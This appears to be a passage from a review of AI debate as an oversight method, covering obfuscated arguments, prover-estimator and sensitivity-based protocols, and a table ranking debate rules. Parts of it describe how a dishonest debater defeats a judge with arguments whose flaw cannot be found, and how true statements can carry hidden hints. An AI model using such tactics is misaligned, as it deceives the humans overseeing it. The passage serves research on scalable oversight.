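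The advice seems to have helped agents change their minds for better reasons. In ordinary debates about the mathematics problems, an agent with a wrong answer was less likely to correct it than an agent with a right answer was to abandon it, by a ratio of 0.85. With TrueMAD, the ratio was almost 2.

The precision scores are harder to interpret, partly because agents in TrueMAD had received three specific comments and so had more to respond to. Simply telling agents to evaluate the others' answers produced about two thirds of TrueMAD's gain in precision, but only about a sixth of its gain in accuracy. More precise rebuttals therefore don't guarantee better answers. The rubric also has no obvious way to give high marks to an agent that has good reasons to agree with a peer.

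These debates had no judge, no assigned sides and no reward for winning, so the results apply to oversight only by analogy. A debater trained to win might respond to an instruction to address a specific argument by choosing the easiest one to answer. Lai tried the targeted-clash prompt on opposing debaters but did not score their engagement.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Most of these rules help only if an honest debater can find the flaw in a bad argument. Barnes found this hard when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but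 couldn't find the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. For a cleaner example, suppose someone multiplies two huge secret primes. A quick test can prove that the result isn't prime without revealing either factor. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims separately that each one contains no factor. One of the ten claims is false, but finding it would take far more computation than either debater has. If the honest debater disputes one of the claims at random, that claim will probably be true.

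The honest debater can still reply directly that one of the ranges must contain a factor, because the test proves that the number isn't prime. But a dishonest debater can reply to a long, correct proof in the same way, by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could handle the prime example, since the honest debater can explain why factors are hard to find. They are more worried about physics, where they believe they could construct convincing obfuscated arguments for every question they studied.

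Treating silence as agreement makes this problem worse. If a debater who can't identify the flaw counts as having conceded, the obfuscated argument wins.

### Answering with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the second debater an easier task than identifying the false claim in an argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

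In the prime example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true and still say that they can't all be true. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she can't exploit his uncertainty. In a simplified version of the scoring, she could pick a claim at random and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and the tenth time she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

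This changes what counts as an adequate answer. Bob only needs to have the right amount of uncertainty, and Alice has to show where his doubts are mistaken. Bob couldn't satisfy a rule that required him to identify a specific error.

The protocol also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can assign low probabilities to many of her claims. She can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. She might lose with a correct proof that depends on every one of a thousand steps.

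Computation is another limit. With *q* claims in each round, the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten, so debaters would have to split arguments into only a few claims at a time. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds on average across questions, not for each one. A revision in July 2026 corrected the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had used a wrong definition of stability.

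In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test the protocol with language models on questions about long texts. They present the work as a study of misaligned incentives, although they carefully designed the rewards to match the theory.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her answer into smaller claims and says which are true. If Bob can show that the conclusion depends too heavily on individual claims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks one claim at random, with weights based on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that claim.

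For example, suppose a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 papers don't. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 26% chance of finding one that doesn't. If Alice had said that 50 papers support the assumption, one bad paper could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50, so he could object that her argument is too fragile.

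One debate may still miss the error. If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of following an error at each level, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching it after three levels. About 190 repeated debates would give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. By comparison, if every claim split into 99 others, there would be about 970,000 claims to check at the bottom of the tree.

The protocol also handles the prime example. Alice's conclusion follows only if all ten claims about the ranges are true, so her argument is too fragile if the limit on sensitivity is four. An honest proof with ten essential steps would fail for the same reason, unless Alice could find a less fragile argument for the conclusion.

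Li and colleagues prove that honest play is the best strategy for both debaters on every question if an honest Alice can find a sufficiently stable argument. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for such problems if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. The paper includes no tests with language models.

Coverage would be a poor measure of Bob's performance here, because he might dispute only one of Alice's 66 papers without dodging anything. It would be fairer to score him on whether he used the right probabilities to choose that paper and whether he objected when her argument was too fragile.

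### True statements that carry a hint

Direct and accurate replies can also convey information that nobody is checking. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in a mathematical model that a debater can stay close to the truth and still win about as often, while its choice of statements reveals information about a separate question. For example, a debater might show that a bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. They didn't test this on judges, so the result doesn't show that such hints would change anyone's beliefs.

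### Which rules have the best evidence

The table ranks the rules by the strength of the evidence that they improve replies or debates, though the order of the lower rows is a matter of judgment. The last column shows whether the studies described above scored replies for responsiveness, so a "no" doesn't mean the rule fails.

| Rule | Main evidence | Replies scored for responsiveness? |
|---|---|---|
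| Address a specific agent's reasoning before revising | Controlled experiments in cooperative debate | Yes, by an AI model |
| Plan replies on a tree of attacks | Small comparisons by human listeners | No, only for persuasiveness |
| Follow one disputed claim | Proofs, and experience with human debates | No |
| Cross-examine earlier copies of the opponent | Proofs, and a few physics debates | No |
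| Answer with probabilities, or dispute a random claim | Proofs, and one training study of the probability version | No |
| Let the judge ask questions | Use in human debates, with mixed results | Yes, in 2023, but with no comparison |
| Quote the exact claim | Use in one study of confidence, with no comparison | No |
| Treat silence as agreement | Experience from competitive debating | No |
| Restate the opponent's view until the opponent accepts it | Plausible reasoning only | No |
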